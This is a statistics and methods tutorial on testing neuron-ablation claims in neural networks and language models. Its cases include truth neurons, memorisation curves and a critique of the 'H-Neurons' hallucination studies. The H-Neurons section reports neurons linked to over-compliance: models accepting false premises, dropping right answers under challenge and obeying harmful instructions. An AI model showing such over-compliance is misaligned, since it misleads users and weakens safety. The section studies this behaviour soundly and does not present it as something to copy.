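The basic safeguard is to split the examples into two parts first, then rank the neurons on one part and measure the curve on the other. Very similar examples, such as two rewordings of one question or two clips of one speaker, should go into the same part. Otherwise a neuron that responds to that speaker can pass the test.

*Unveiling Language Competence Neurons* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In one task, the model continued sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because", which people tend to continue with "he", and "Gary feared Anna because", which they tend to continue with "she". Duan and colleagues ranked the neurons on half of the sentences and tested them on the other half, scoring the model's preference for the expected word over the alternative. In two other tasks, the model had to infer gender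 from the sound of an invented name and match invented words such as "bouba" to round or spiky shapes.

| Test score | Causes ("scared", "feared") | Gender of names | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Top 50 neurons off | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 50 random neurons off | 0.57 | 0.52 | −0.12 |
| Top 50 neurons doubled | 3.47 | 1.13 | −0.38 |

The effect on causes carries over well to new sentences. The result for names is less certain, because there were only 16 test items and the intact model's score was barely distinguishable from zero. A ranking always produces a top 50, even for the shapes task, which GPT-2 XL could not do. Duan and colleagues chose those 50 neurons for favouring the right answer on the selection words, but doubling the neurons' activations did not help on the test words.

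When examples are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them. With 200 examples, the experimenter can rank the neurons on 160, measure the curve on the other 40, and repeat this five times so that each example is used for testing once. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the neurons must be selected afresh each time. This gives five different sets of neurons, so the average curve is evidence about the selection method rather than about any one set.

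Plotting the curves for the selection data and the test data together also helps, because the gap between them shows how much of the apparent effect came from overfitting.

Choosing the test questions can be circular too. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes a study that groups neurons by their baseline activity and then finds that the quiet ones have become more active. Extreme measurements are partly luck, so they tend to be less extreme the second time. Researchers who study language models often keep only the questions that the intact model answered correctly. If the model samples its answers at random and gets each question right 80% of the time, its score on those questions will fall from 100% to 80% on a second run, even with no neurons deactivated. Running the intact model again on the same questions gives the correct score to compare against.

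### Choosing the number of neurons

Splitting the data protects the result only if the experimenter also chooses N, and any other setting that affects the set, without looking at the test data. Suppose switching off the neurons has no real effect, and each measured drop in accuracy has a standard error of 2 points. An experimenter who tries ten independent sets and reports the largest drop will report a drop of about 3 points on average. Sets of different sizes from one ranking share many neurons, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it. Reporting the whole curve avoids the problem, because readers can see every N that the experimenter tried.

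In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that help models choose true answers over false ones. Citing the work on double dipping, they used half of their questions to select neurons and the other half for statistical tests. They also used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 350,208 neurons, this would require a p-value below 0.00000014.

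These precautions did not cover one setting, the minimum score a neuron needed to enter the set. This minimum was a percentage of the highest score, and Li, Cao and colleagues adjusted the percentage for each model until they saw "a noticeable performance difference" while the model could still follow instructions. They settled on percentages between 1% and 25%, which gave sets of 35 to 655 neurons. They do not say which half of the questions they used to judge the difference. If it was the test half, they partly fitted the size of the set to the result.

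Fitting to the selection data is unlikely to explain the largest effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off 37 neurons lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 43.3%, while switching off random neurons left it at 62.1%. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%. The questions have two options, so the intact OLMo model had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. The small drop still counted as significant because it recurred over ten runs with the answers in different orders. Those runs all used the same questions, so they measure the effect of answer order but don't test whether the drop would recur on new questions.

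### New wordings, answer orders and datasets

Test questions from the same dataset as the selection questions share its quirks. For example, TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to Li, Cao and colleagues, simple rules that ignore the questions can score 79.6% on its original multiple-choice version by using patterns in the answers. A neuron that detects those patterns would pass a test on held-out questions from this dataset even if it had nothing to do with truth. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore used a newer version with two answer options.

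Changing the order of the options is the easiest further check. Li and colleagues selected their "good" and "bad" neurons using just five questions per task, then asked each of 100 test questions with the options in three different orders. In one of their two measures, a model counted as understanding a question only if it answered correctly at least twice. Someone guessing among four options would get 25% of single questions right but would pass this stricter test only 15.6% of the time. The large effects on the test questions also show that a few examples can be enough to find influential neurons, although using so few increases the risk of accidental matches.

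Rewording checks whether the neurons respond to particular words. Lin and colleagues replaced "angry" with synonyms such as "furious" and obtained nearly the same effect.

A second dataset is a stronger test because it changes the topics, the style and often the format. Li, Cao and colleagues switched off the neurons they had found with TruthfulQA and tested on TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) and MMLU (exam questions). The effect extended to both datasets in Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy fell from 70.2% to 62.4% on TriviaQA and from 61.3% to 53.9% on MMLU.

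An effect that transfers to other datasets can still be general damage, and they give no results for random neurons on these two datasets. In OLMo 2 7B, accuracy on MMLU fell from 50.8% to 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On TriviaQA, which they had converted to two options, it fell by only 0.6 points. If the 655 neurons carried a general sense of truth, deactivating them should clearly lower accuracy on both. The neurons may instead have helped the model handle the format of MMLU. Control tasks and random sets are therefore necessary on the second dataset too.

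### Choosing the neurons again

The checks so far test whether an effect recurs. A claim about particular neurons also needs evidence that a slightly different sample of examples would have led to the same ones. To find out, the experimenter draws a new sample of the same size from the selection data, with replacement, and repeats the whole selection. After several rounds, the overlap between each pair of sets A and B is

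J(A, B) = (neurons in both sets) ÷ (neurons in either set).

This is the Jaccard similarity, J, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no neurons in common. Two sets of ten neurons that share six have J = 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43. This is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared, 60%, because the denominator counts the unshared neurons of both sets. For sets of equal size, that fraction is 2J ÷ (1 + J).

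Resampling is a lenient test because each sample contains about 63% of the original examples, so any two samples have many in common. Sets selected from entirely new data would probably overlap less. Even a high overlap does not show that the neurons matter, since a stable ranking can consistently pick the wrong ones. A low overlap may mean that the ranking is mostly noise, or that several neurons carry the same information and chance decides which of them the method picks. The deactivation curves can distinguish these two cases. If sets from different samples share few neurons but all produce the same selective collapse on the test data, the effect is real and the exact choice of neurons is arbitrary. If none of them does, the original set was probably a chance result.

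### The claim about hallucination neurons

A prominent recent claim illustrates most of these problems. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons can predict when it will hallucinate (give a plausible but false answer), and that these neurons causally affect how readily the model complies with its user.

They chose the neurons as follows:

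1. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting that it did not know.
2. Another model marked the words that contained the actual answer, such as a name.
3. For each neuron, they divided the size of its term hᵢvᵢ by the size of its layer's whole output, and averaged this ratio over the answer words and over the remaining words separately.
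4. They trained a sparse classifier to separate the answer words of false responses from everything else. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-Neurons".

In Gemma 3 4B, this gave about 35 neurons out of 348,160. With so many more neurons than examples, a linear classifier could separate almost any two groups of training answers, including randomly labelled ones. Gao and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on new answers and compared them with classifiers built on the same number of random neurons. Besides TriviaQA, they used biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly, with the result for random neurons in brackets.

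| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

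The chosen neurons did better in every case except Llama 3.1 8B on invented things. This is good evidence that they predict the behaviour, because the test used new answers and included subjects not used in the selection.

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise, followed misleading information in the prompt, abandoned a right answer when challenged, or obeyed a harmful instruction. These compliance rates generally rose with the factor, with some dips. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit increase in the factor for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form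 of it.

The evidence from the interventions is weaker than the evidence that the neurons predict hallucination. Gao and colleagues don't describe a comparison with a random set of neurons, and multiplying any neurons' activations by 3 might make a model less careful. The four tests also measure compliance rather than false answers to ordinary factual questions, so the link to hallucination depends partly on interpretation.

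The choice of set size could also make some results circular. Gao and colleagues chose the strength of the sparsity penalty, which determines how many neurons remain, using the sum of two scores: the classifier's accuracy on held-out answers and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed. Finding later that suppression leaves TriviaQA performance intact would therefore show little, because they selected the set partly for that property. They did not use the four compliance tests to make this choice, so the tuning does not make those tests' results circular.

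### The re-examination

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the selection with Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They used questions from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, which consists of questions people typed into a search engine. Their neuron sets had two to ten neurons each, fewer than the original sets.

The Gemma classifiers still predicted better than chance (0.5), scoring 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics to test whether the particular neurons were special. The table gives the Gemma results for the three diagnostics that concern a single dataset.

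| Diagnostic | Sign of trouble | TriviaQA, 10 neurons | BioASQ, 8 neurons | NQ-Open, 4 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a correlation above 0.7 with some neuron outside the set | More than about 30% | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Jaccard overlap between resampled selections | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the set that a non-sparse classifier also ranks at the top | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

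Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close match outside the set. Sparse classifiers tend to keep only one of several similar neurons, and small differences in the data can determine which one. The non-sparse classifier spreads its weight over all of them. This explains why the two classifiers favoured such different neurons.

Cavus and colleagues do not report how many ordinary neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with at least one of the other 348,000. If most do, the figure of 19 out of 22 describes the network in general rather than these neurons in particular, though it would still mean that the chosen neurons are not unique.

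Another check compares the neuron sets from different datasets. The sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared no neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four, far more than the 0.0002 that two random sets of this size would share on average. One of those four, in layer 16, also appeared in MedGemma's set for BioASQ.

No neuron appeared in every set, but this is not strong evidence against a common mechanism. The Jaccard overlap between the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets was 0.29. Resampling within each of those datasets gave overlaps of only 0.47 to 0.69, so that range is a more natural baseline than 1. The NQ-Open set had only four neurons and predicted poorly, so it could easily have missed a neuron that the others contained.

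The classifiers also transferred between datasets better than the neurons did. The classifier trained on TriviaQA scored 0.87 on BioASQ. The one trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ even though the NQ-Open and BioASQ sets had no neurons in common, so different neurons can evidently carry much the same signal.

That signal may be limited to factual questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains and five models and tested each classifier in every domain. The average score was 0.78 within a domain and 0.56 across domains. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including in domains such as judging the sentiment of financial news, moral judgement and finding security flaws in code. A wrong label for a news item has little in common with an invented fact, so this broad definition may partly explain the low score across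 domains. When they retrained the classifiers with different random seeds, the average Jaccard overlap was 0.47, similar to the results of Cavus and colleagues.

### Testing the causal claim against its own table

For the remaining diagnostic, Cavus and colleagues set the chosen neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. They used 500 questions and five random seeds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

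| | Intact | Chosen neurons off | Chosen neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ (7 neurons) | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the chosen neurons has a significant effect that random neurons do not reproduce, but their significance test compares the chosen neurons with the intact model, not with the random ones. In Gemma, switching off the chosen neurons lowered the score by 2.4 points, and switching off the random set lowered it by 1.4. Only the difference of 1.0 point, or five questions in 500, could be specific to the chosen neurons. The paper does not report a paired test between the two sets, which would show whether that difference is more than chance.

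In MedGemma, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing the random set raised it by 1.8. The 2.7-point gap is weak evidence that the chosen neurons matter, because suppressing a handful of random neurons moved accuracy twice as far as suppressing the chosen ones. To decide whether the chosen neurons matter, we would need to test many random sets and see how widely their results vary.

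It is also surprising that switching these neurons off made right answers rarer, if the neurons cause false answers. The original theory could still explain this. Cavus and colleagues counted every refusal as wrong, so a model that had become less eager to comply might refuse more often and score lower. Counting refusals and false answers separately would test this. A simpler explanation is that changing the activations mildly damaged the models in general, since doubling them also lowered accuracy in both models. Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities, and they name doing so as the most important follow-up.

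Their experiment does not refute the causal claim by Gao and colleagues, because it tested something different from the original tests, which measured compliance, used factors up to 3, and in Gemma 3 4B involved about 35 neurons rather than nine. Repeating those tests with matched random sets would be more informative than measuring accuracy again.

### Prediction, effect and uniqueness

The dispute involves three separate claims, each needing different evidence: that the neurons predict hallucination, that they affect the model's behaviour, and that no other neurons affect it.

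| Claim | Evidence it needs | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons predict the behaviour | Better predictions than random neurons give, on new questions and other datasets | Good for factual questions, weak across very different tasks |
| The neurons affect the behaviour | A larger change than random sets cause, on test data, with other abilities intact | Suggestive for compliance, very weak for factual accuracy |
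| Only these neurons do | The same neurons in repeated selections, and no similar effect from others | Repeated selections disagree, and nobody has tested the close matches |

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. A classifier can predict hallucination from neurons that the model does not use when it answers. Neurons can also affect an answer without being the only ones that do, and if dozens of others have the same effect, a list of nine is a sample from a larger group. The low overlap between selections suggests that the neurons are not unique, but it is not evidence against their predictive power.

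Cavus and colleagues propose, but leave for future work, intervening on neurons that correlate strongly with the H-Neurons. This control would bear on both the effect of the H-Neurons and their uniqueness. If switching off the correlated neurons changed compliance as much as switching off the H-Neurons, the claim should be about the whole group. If it changed nothing while switching off the H-Neurons had a clear effect, the H-Neurons would be more distinctive than the diagnostics suggest.

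## Using the curve to detect a network that has memorised its data

A network can overfit by memorising its training answers instead of learning a pattern that works on new examples. To detect this, the experimenter switches units off in random order and measures how fast accuracy falls. The curve describes the network as a whole, and a fast fall does not identify the neurons responsible for a behaviour, because the order is random and the curve is an average over several orders.

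### Networks trained on shuffled labels

Morcos and colleagues introduced this use of the curve in 2018. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". A network couldn't predict a shuffled label from the picture, so it had to memorise the label. They used small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), 11-layer networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

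They then set a growing fraction of units to zero, in ten random orders, and measured accuracy on the training data, because no network can predict shuffled labels for new images. Every network started near 100%. Accuracy fell significantly faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. Adding random noise to all units, which they tried on the digits and CIFAR-10, also reduced accuracy more in the networks that had memorised their data.

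Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so they also trained 200 networks with the same design on the correct CIFAR-10 labels. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images withstood the loss of units better than the five that did worst.

### The area under the curve

To compare many networks, Morcos and colleagues reduced each curve to one number. If A(f) is the accuracy with a fraction f of the units off, the area under the curve is

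area = ∫₀¹ A(f) df,

which is the average accuracy over all fractions from none to all. Here are two invented curves for a task with ten classes, with the points joined by straight lines to compute the area:

| Units off | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that learned a pattern | 100% | 98% | 85% | 42% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Network that memorised | 100% | 60% | 25% | 12% | 10% | 0.38 |

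Computing the area requires only training data, so it could help researchers choose between networks without setting aside a test set. Morcos and colleagues tried this with 96 combinations of training settings on CIFAR-10, training two networks with each. The rank correlation between area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then drew random groups of 48 settings and picked the setting with the largest area from each. It was the best in its group 13% of the time, among the best five 83% and among the best ten 98%, compared with about 2%, 10% and 21% for a random pick. Choosing by area is a good way to avoid poor settings but rarely finds the best one, though on average the chosen setting's test accuracy was only about one point below the best.

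The area may also show when to stop training. In a digit network, it began to drop when the training and test losses diverged, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

In *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018) confirmed the relationship but found it weaker. Across 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the area and the error on new images was −0.61. For a measure based on compressing the activations instead of removing units, the correlation was −0.82.

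In *AL2*, El Helou, Dümbgen and Süsstrunk (2020) tracked the area while training networks on digits with 75% of the labels wrong.

| Epoch | Test accuracy, plain network | Area | Test accuracy, with dropout | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.2% | 0.35 | 96.1% | 0.82 |
| 200 | 45.3% | 0.19 | 96.5% | 0.80 |
| 300 | 25.3% | 0.16 | 95.9% | 0.76 |
| 400 | 23.8% | 0.15 | 92.7% | 0.70 |
| 700 | 25.8% | 0.15 | 55.4% | 0.41 |

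The area and test accuracy fall together, but they would do so even if the networks had not become more fragile. El Helou and colleagues probably scored the answers against the correct labels, because a network that recognises digits correctly would disagree with three-quarters of the training labels and could hardly reach an area of 0.82 if scored against them. If so, each curve starts near the test accuracy, and a drop in test accuracy is enough to shrink the area. The best evidence for the diagnostic comes from the first 300 epochs with dropout, when the area shrank from 0.82 to 0.76 while test accuracy stayed at about 96%, giving some warning of the later collapse.

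*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) follows a small network that first memorised sums and later learned the rule behind them, a delay known as grokking. After 1,000 epochs, when accuracy on new sums had begun to rise, switching off even a small share of units lowered it, but after about 1,500 epochs, switching off up to 20% hardly changed it. Because accuracy on new sums was near zero while the network was only memorising, these curves cannot show how fragile the memorised answers were.

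### Why memorised answers are more fragile

Morcos and colleagues offer a rough explanation based on description length, which is the length of the shortest full description of what a network has learned. A rule has a short description however many examples it covers, but a list of random labels needs a separate entry for each one, so a network that memorises should use more of its units. If one network uses 100 of its 1,000 units and another of the same size uses 600, switching off 20 units at random removes on average two useful units from the first and 12 from the second.

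Redundancy may also contribute. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 500 neurons to add numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. The neurons that implement the rule have weights that rise and fall like waves. The rule needs only 49 frequencies, so there is room for about ten neurons at each frequency, and removing one does little harm. Doshi and colleagues argue that memorised answers lack this redundancy.

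A single network can contain both kinds of neuron. When 35% of the training answers were wrong, the network memorised the wrong answers and still got nearly all new sums right. Doshi and colleagues removed its neurons one at a time, starting with the least wave-like. Accuracy on the memorised wrong answers fell steadily, while accuracy on new sums stayed high. Starting with the most wave-like neurons had the opposite effect. The area under a random-order curve would combine the two groups in one number.

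In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), Maini, Mozer and colleagues compared individual images within one network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. Then, taking one image at a time, they removed the units most important to it until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 units on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones, so memorised answers were more fragile than others in the same network.

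### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout disables a random fraction of a network's units during training. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network could still memorise its data under dropout by copying each stored answer to just enough units to survive this. They tested the idea on digits with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%. Networks trained on correct labels and on shuffled labels both lost little accuracy until the fraction of units switched off reached the dropout fraction. Past that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on shuffled labels. The curve therefore has to extend well past the dropout fraction to reveal memorisation.

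Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread over a batch of examples. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with it were consistently more robust to the loss of units than networks trained without it. But it made almost no difference in the experiment by El Helou and colleagues, where the area after 100 epochs was 0.35 both with and without it. They used mostly wrong labels and removed units from only one layer, which may explain why their result differed. Since training methods can change the area, it is safest to compare networks of the same design trained with the same methods.

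### When important directions are removed

Collins and colleagues also found the reverse result when they removed directions, which are weighted combinations of units, instead of single units. Subtracting the directions that accounted for most of a layer's activity did more harm to the networks that had not memorised than to those that had. They therefore dispute the broader claim that networks which generalise well depend less on single directions.

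An invented example shows that both results can be true. In one network, 100 units all carry the same signal, which is enough to answer every question. In another, each of 100 units stores the answers to a different 1% of the questions.

| Removed | Same signal in every unit | Different answers in each unit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random units | Signal halved, answers still correct | Half the answers lost |
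| The most important direction | All answers lost | 1% of the answers lost |

In the network with the shared signal, the most important direction is the sum of all 100 units. Removing that direction deletes the signal from every unit, while removing random units leaves copies in the units that remain.

A network can therefore be robust to random removal but fragile under targeted removal. For example, when Qin and colleagues tested language models with about 70 billion parameters, performance declined gradually as random neurons were removed but collapsed after the removal of three to seven critical ones. So a steep curve for ranked neurons is not a sign of memorisation.

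### Selectivity and importance

The finding that highly selective units are often unimportant comes from the same 2018 study. Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

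Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time and measured the change in test loss. For digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. For CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. The researchers warn that explaining a network by its most selective units may be misleading.

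Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy can hide the effect of removing a selective unit. They tested a network that recognises 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

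Comparing units from different layers can also hide a relationship between selectivity and importance. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) found that units in deeper layers tend to be more selective but also more redundant. Selective units can therefore seem unimportant in a ranking of the whole network because they are in deeper layers. Within a single layer, removing more selective units usually did more harm. This held for networks with ReLU but was less clear with batch normalisation, which may be why Morcos and colleagues found no relationship within the later layers of their CIFAR-10 networks.

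Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, penalised selectivity while training a CIFAR-10 network and reduced it by a factor of 2.5 without lowering test accuracy. Networks evidently do not need very selective units to do the task, but a network that has such units may still use them.

Neurons chosen by what they respond to are therefore only candidate causes of a behaviour. It is better to compare them within a layer and measure how switching them off affects the class or behaviour they respond to, rather than overall accuracy. Even then, the effect may be small. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), switching off hundreds of neurons ranked for a grammatical attribute usually left the error rate unchanged. In one test on Spanish gender, switching off 50 such neurons gave an error rate of 1%, while shifting their activations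 gave 49%.

### Does the diagnostic work for transformers?

Whether the 2018 memorisation test works on transformers is still an open question. A literature search found no repeat of the test on them, though some studies are similar. Pochinkov and colleagues switched off random attention neurons in OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, but they were comparing values to replace the neurons' activations with, not models that had memorised more or less. Doshi and colleagues examined the weights of small transformers but did not remove neurons.

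Language models also differ from the image classifiers in ways that could weaken the diagnostic. They do not predict their training text perfectly, so the curves of two models may start at different heights. Memorisation may be confined to a small part of the model. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single attention head stopped the smaller Pythia models from reproducing memorised passages. Random removal might miss that head, and losing a few memorised passages would hardly affect an average over ordinary text.

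Memorised answers may also depend on the same computations that a model uses to answer new questions. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied models that had memorised wrong answers to questions that take two steps of reasoning. Deleting the result of the first step substantially harmed recall of the memorised answers, and harmed accuracy on new questions even more. If this is typical, removing neurons may damage recall and general ability together, and how quickly performance falls would be a poor guide to how much a model has memorised.

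## A worked test and how to report it

The numbers in this example are invented. A model with 400,000 feed-forward neurons recognises emotions in speech, and a researcher suspects that a small share of those neurons is responsible for this ability.

The researcher has 2,000 recordings, each from a different speaker and paired with a question that offers four emotions as answers. They randomly assign 1,000 recordings to the selection data and keep the other 1,000 for the test. The four emotions are equally common, so guessing at random or always giving the same answer scores 25%. The control task is to identify the spoken language, with 1,000 test questions in the same format.

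Using only the selection data, the researcher ranks the neurons by a signed gradient score and draws a first curve, which falls clearly at N = 400. Before running any test question, they write down the plan:

1. Set the activations to zero at every token.
2. Double N from 25 to 6,400, which gives nine values.
3. Make 99 random orders for comparison, each of which replaces every neuron on the list with a random one from the same layer.
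4. Treat N = 400 as the main comparison and the rest of the curve as description.

Accuracy on the test data stayed within a point of its starting value at N = 25 and N = 50.

| N | Emotion, ranked neurons off | Retained above chance | Emotion, random neurons off (mean) | Language, ranked neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 100% | 81.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 80% | 98% | 80.9% | 90% |
| 200 | 76% | 91% | 80.8% | 90% |
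| 400 | 62% | 66% | 80.5% | 89% |
| 800 | 44% | 34% | 79.6% | 88% |
| 1,600 | 31% | 11% | 78.0% | 87% |
| 3,200 | 27% | 4% | 69.0% | 74% |
| 6,400 | 25% | 0% | 38.0% | 33% |

The third column is the share of the model's lead over guessing that remains. At N = 400 it is (62 − 25) ÷ (81 − 25) = 66%, and at N = 1,600 it is (31 − 25) ÷ (81 − 25) = 11%.

The onset of decline is 400 neurons for emotion and 3,200 for language, where a decline begins once accuracy has lost more than 10% of its starting value and stays down. The effect is therefore selective at 400, 800 and 1,600 neurons. At 3,200, deactivating the ranked neurons still reduces emotion accuracy far more than deactivating random ones, but language accuracy has also fallen by 16 points, and at 6,400 the model is failing at every task.

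### An interval for each accuracy

With n questions and an accuracy of p, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

On 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 62% is 59% to 65%. With 1,600 neurons off, accuracy was 31%, with an interval of 28% to 34%. That interval excludes the 25% expected from guessing, so the model was still doing slightly better than guessing.

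The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model answered none of 50 questions correctly, the formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the true accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses for its accuracies, gives 0% to 7% in that case. In the middle of the range, the two formulas give nearly the same interval.

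### Testing against random sets

If the ranked set were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any place when we sort all the sets by the damage they do. With m random sets, of which b do at least as much damage as the ranked one, the p-value is therefore

p = (1 + b) ÷ (1 + m).

The number of random sets limits how small p can be:

| Random sets | 5 | 19 | 99 | 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
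| Smallest possible p | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

In the example, all 99 random sets leave accuracy between 79% and 82% at N = 400, so b = 0 and p = 0.01. With only five random sets, the same 18.5-point gap could not have been significant by this test.

A common mistake is to compute b ÷ m instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives an example from genetics. With 30,000 genes and 1,000 random rearrangements of the data for each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene had any effect, and no correction for multiple tests can remove those zeros. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real result as one of the draws. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the resulting test is exact under stated conditions.

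*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies the same idea to circuits, which are connected parts of a model that supposedly carry out a task. It calls a circuit partially necessary if, at least a chosen fraction of the time, removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit.

Lin and colleagues had only five random sets for each label in their steering experiment, so they used a different test. They computed

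t = (x − x̄) ÷ (s · √(1 + 1/m)),

where x is the score of the chosen set (after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale), and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the random sets' scores. This can give a very small p-value from five sets. If five random sets in our example scored 80.1%, 80.3%, 80.5%, 80.7% and 80.9%, then t would be about 53 even without the transformation, and p would be below one in a million.

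The t-test assumes that the random sets' scores follow a bell curve, which may be false. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, tested neurons that respond to elements of the Python language, such as the "for" loop, in a model trained on code. A few of the random sets included neurons that the model relied on heavily, and the spread of the random results kept growing as Wilam drew more sets. Suppose one random set in 50 does as much damage as the ranked set. Five draws would miss all such sets 90% of the time, and the t-test would then give a p-value of one in a million when the correct value is about one in 50.

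Wilam therefore compared the damage from each chosen set with the average damage from 200 random sets. At the end of the model's training, the chosen set did more damage for 14 of 16 language elements. If more and less damage were equally likely, the probability of 14 or more would be 0.002. In a stricter test of each element separately, only eight of the 16 chosen sets did more damage than every one of 320 random sets, so the evidence that such neurons generally matter is stronger than the evidence for any particular element.

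### Comparing answers question by question

The model answers the same questions before and after the deactivation, so the researcher can also see which answers changed. At N = 400:

| | Right with neurons off | Wrong with neurons off |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the intact model | 595 | 215 |
| Wrong in the intact model | 25 | 165 |

McNemar's test compares the L = 215 answers lost with the G = 25 gained. The statistic is

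χ² = (|L − G| − 1)² ÷ (L + G) = 189² ÷ 240 = 149,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With few changed answers, it is better to compute the probability exactly, as for a series of coin tosses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) does this in a one-sided form to detect whether a compressed or otherwise modified model has become less accurate. A one-sided test suits a deactivation experiment if the researcher predicted a loss beforehand.

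A significant result on the paired test shows only that the model got worse. Suppose one random set of 1,600 neurons lowers accuracy from 81% to 78%, with 45 answers lost and 15 gained. Then χ² = 29² ÷ 60 = 14, and p is about 0.0002. Because even a random set can have a significant effect, the paired test cannot replace the comparison with random sets. The researcher still needs the paired test or an interval to judge whether the result would hold on new questions, since the comparison with random sets gives little evidence about that.

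For control tasks an interval is more useful than a test, because a loss that is not significant may still be large. The 95% interval for a change in accuracy on n questions is

(L − G) ÷ n ± 1.96 · √(L + G − (L − G)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

If 48 of the 1,000 language answers change from right to wrong at N = 1,600 and 18 change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.6. Deactivation therefore harms the control task slightly, but much less than emotion recognition, where accuracy fell by 50 points.

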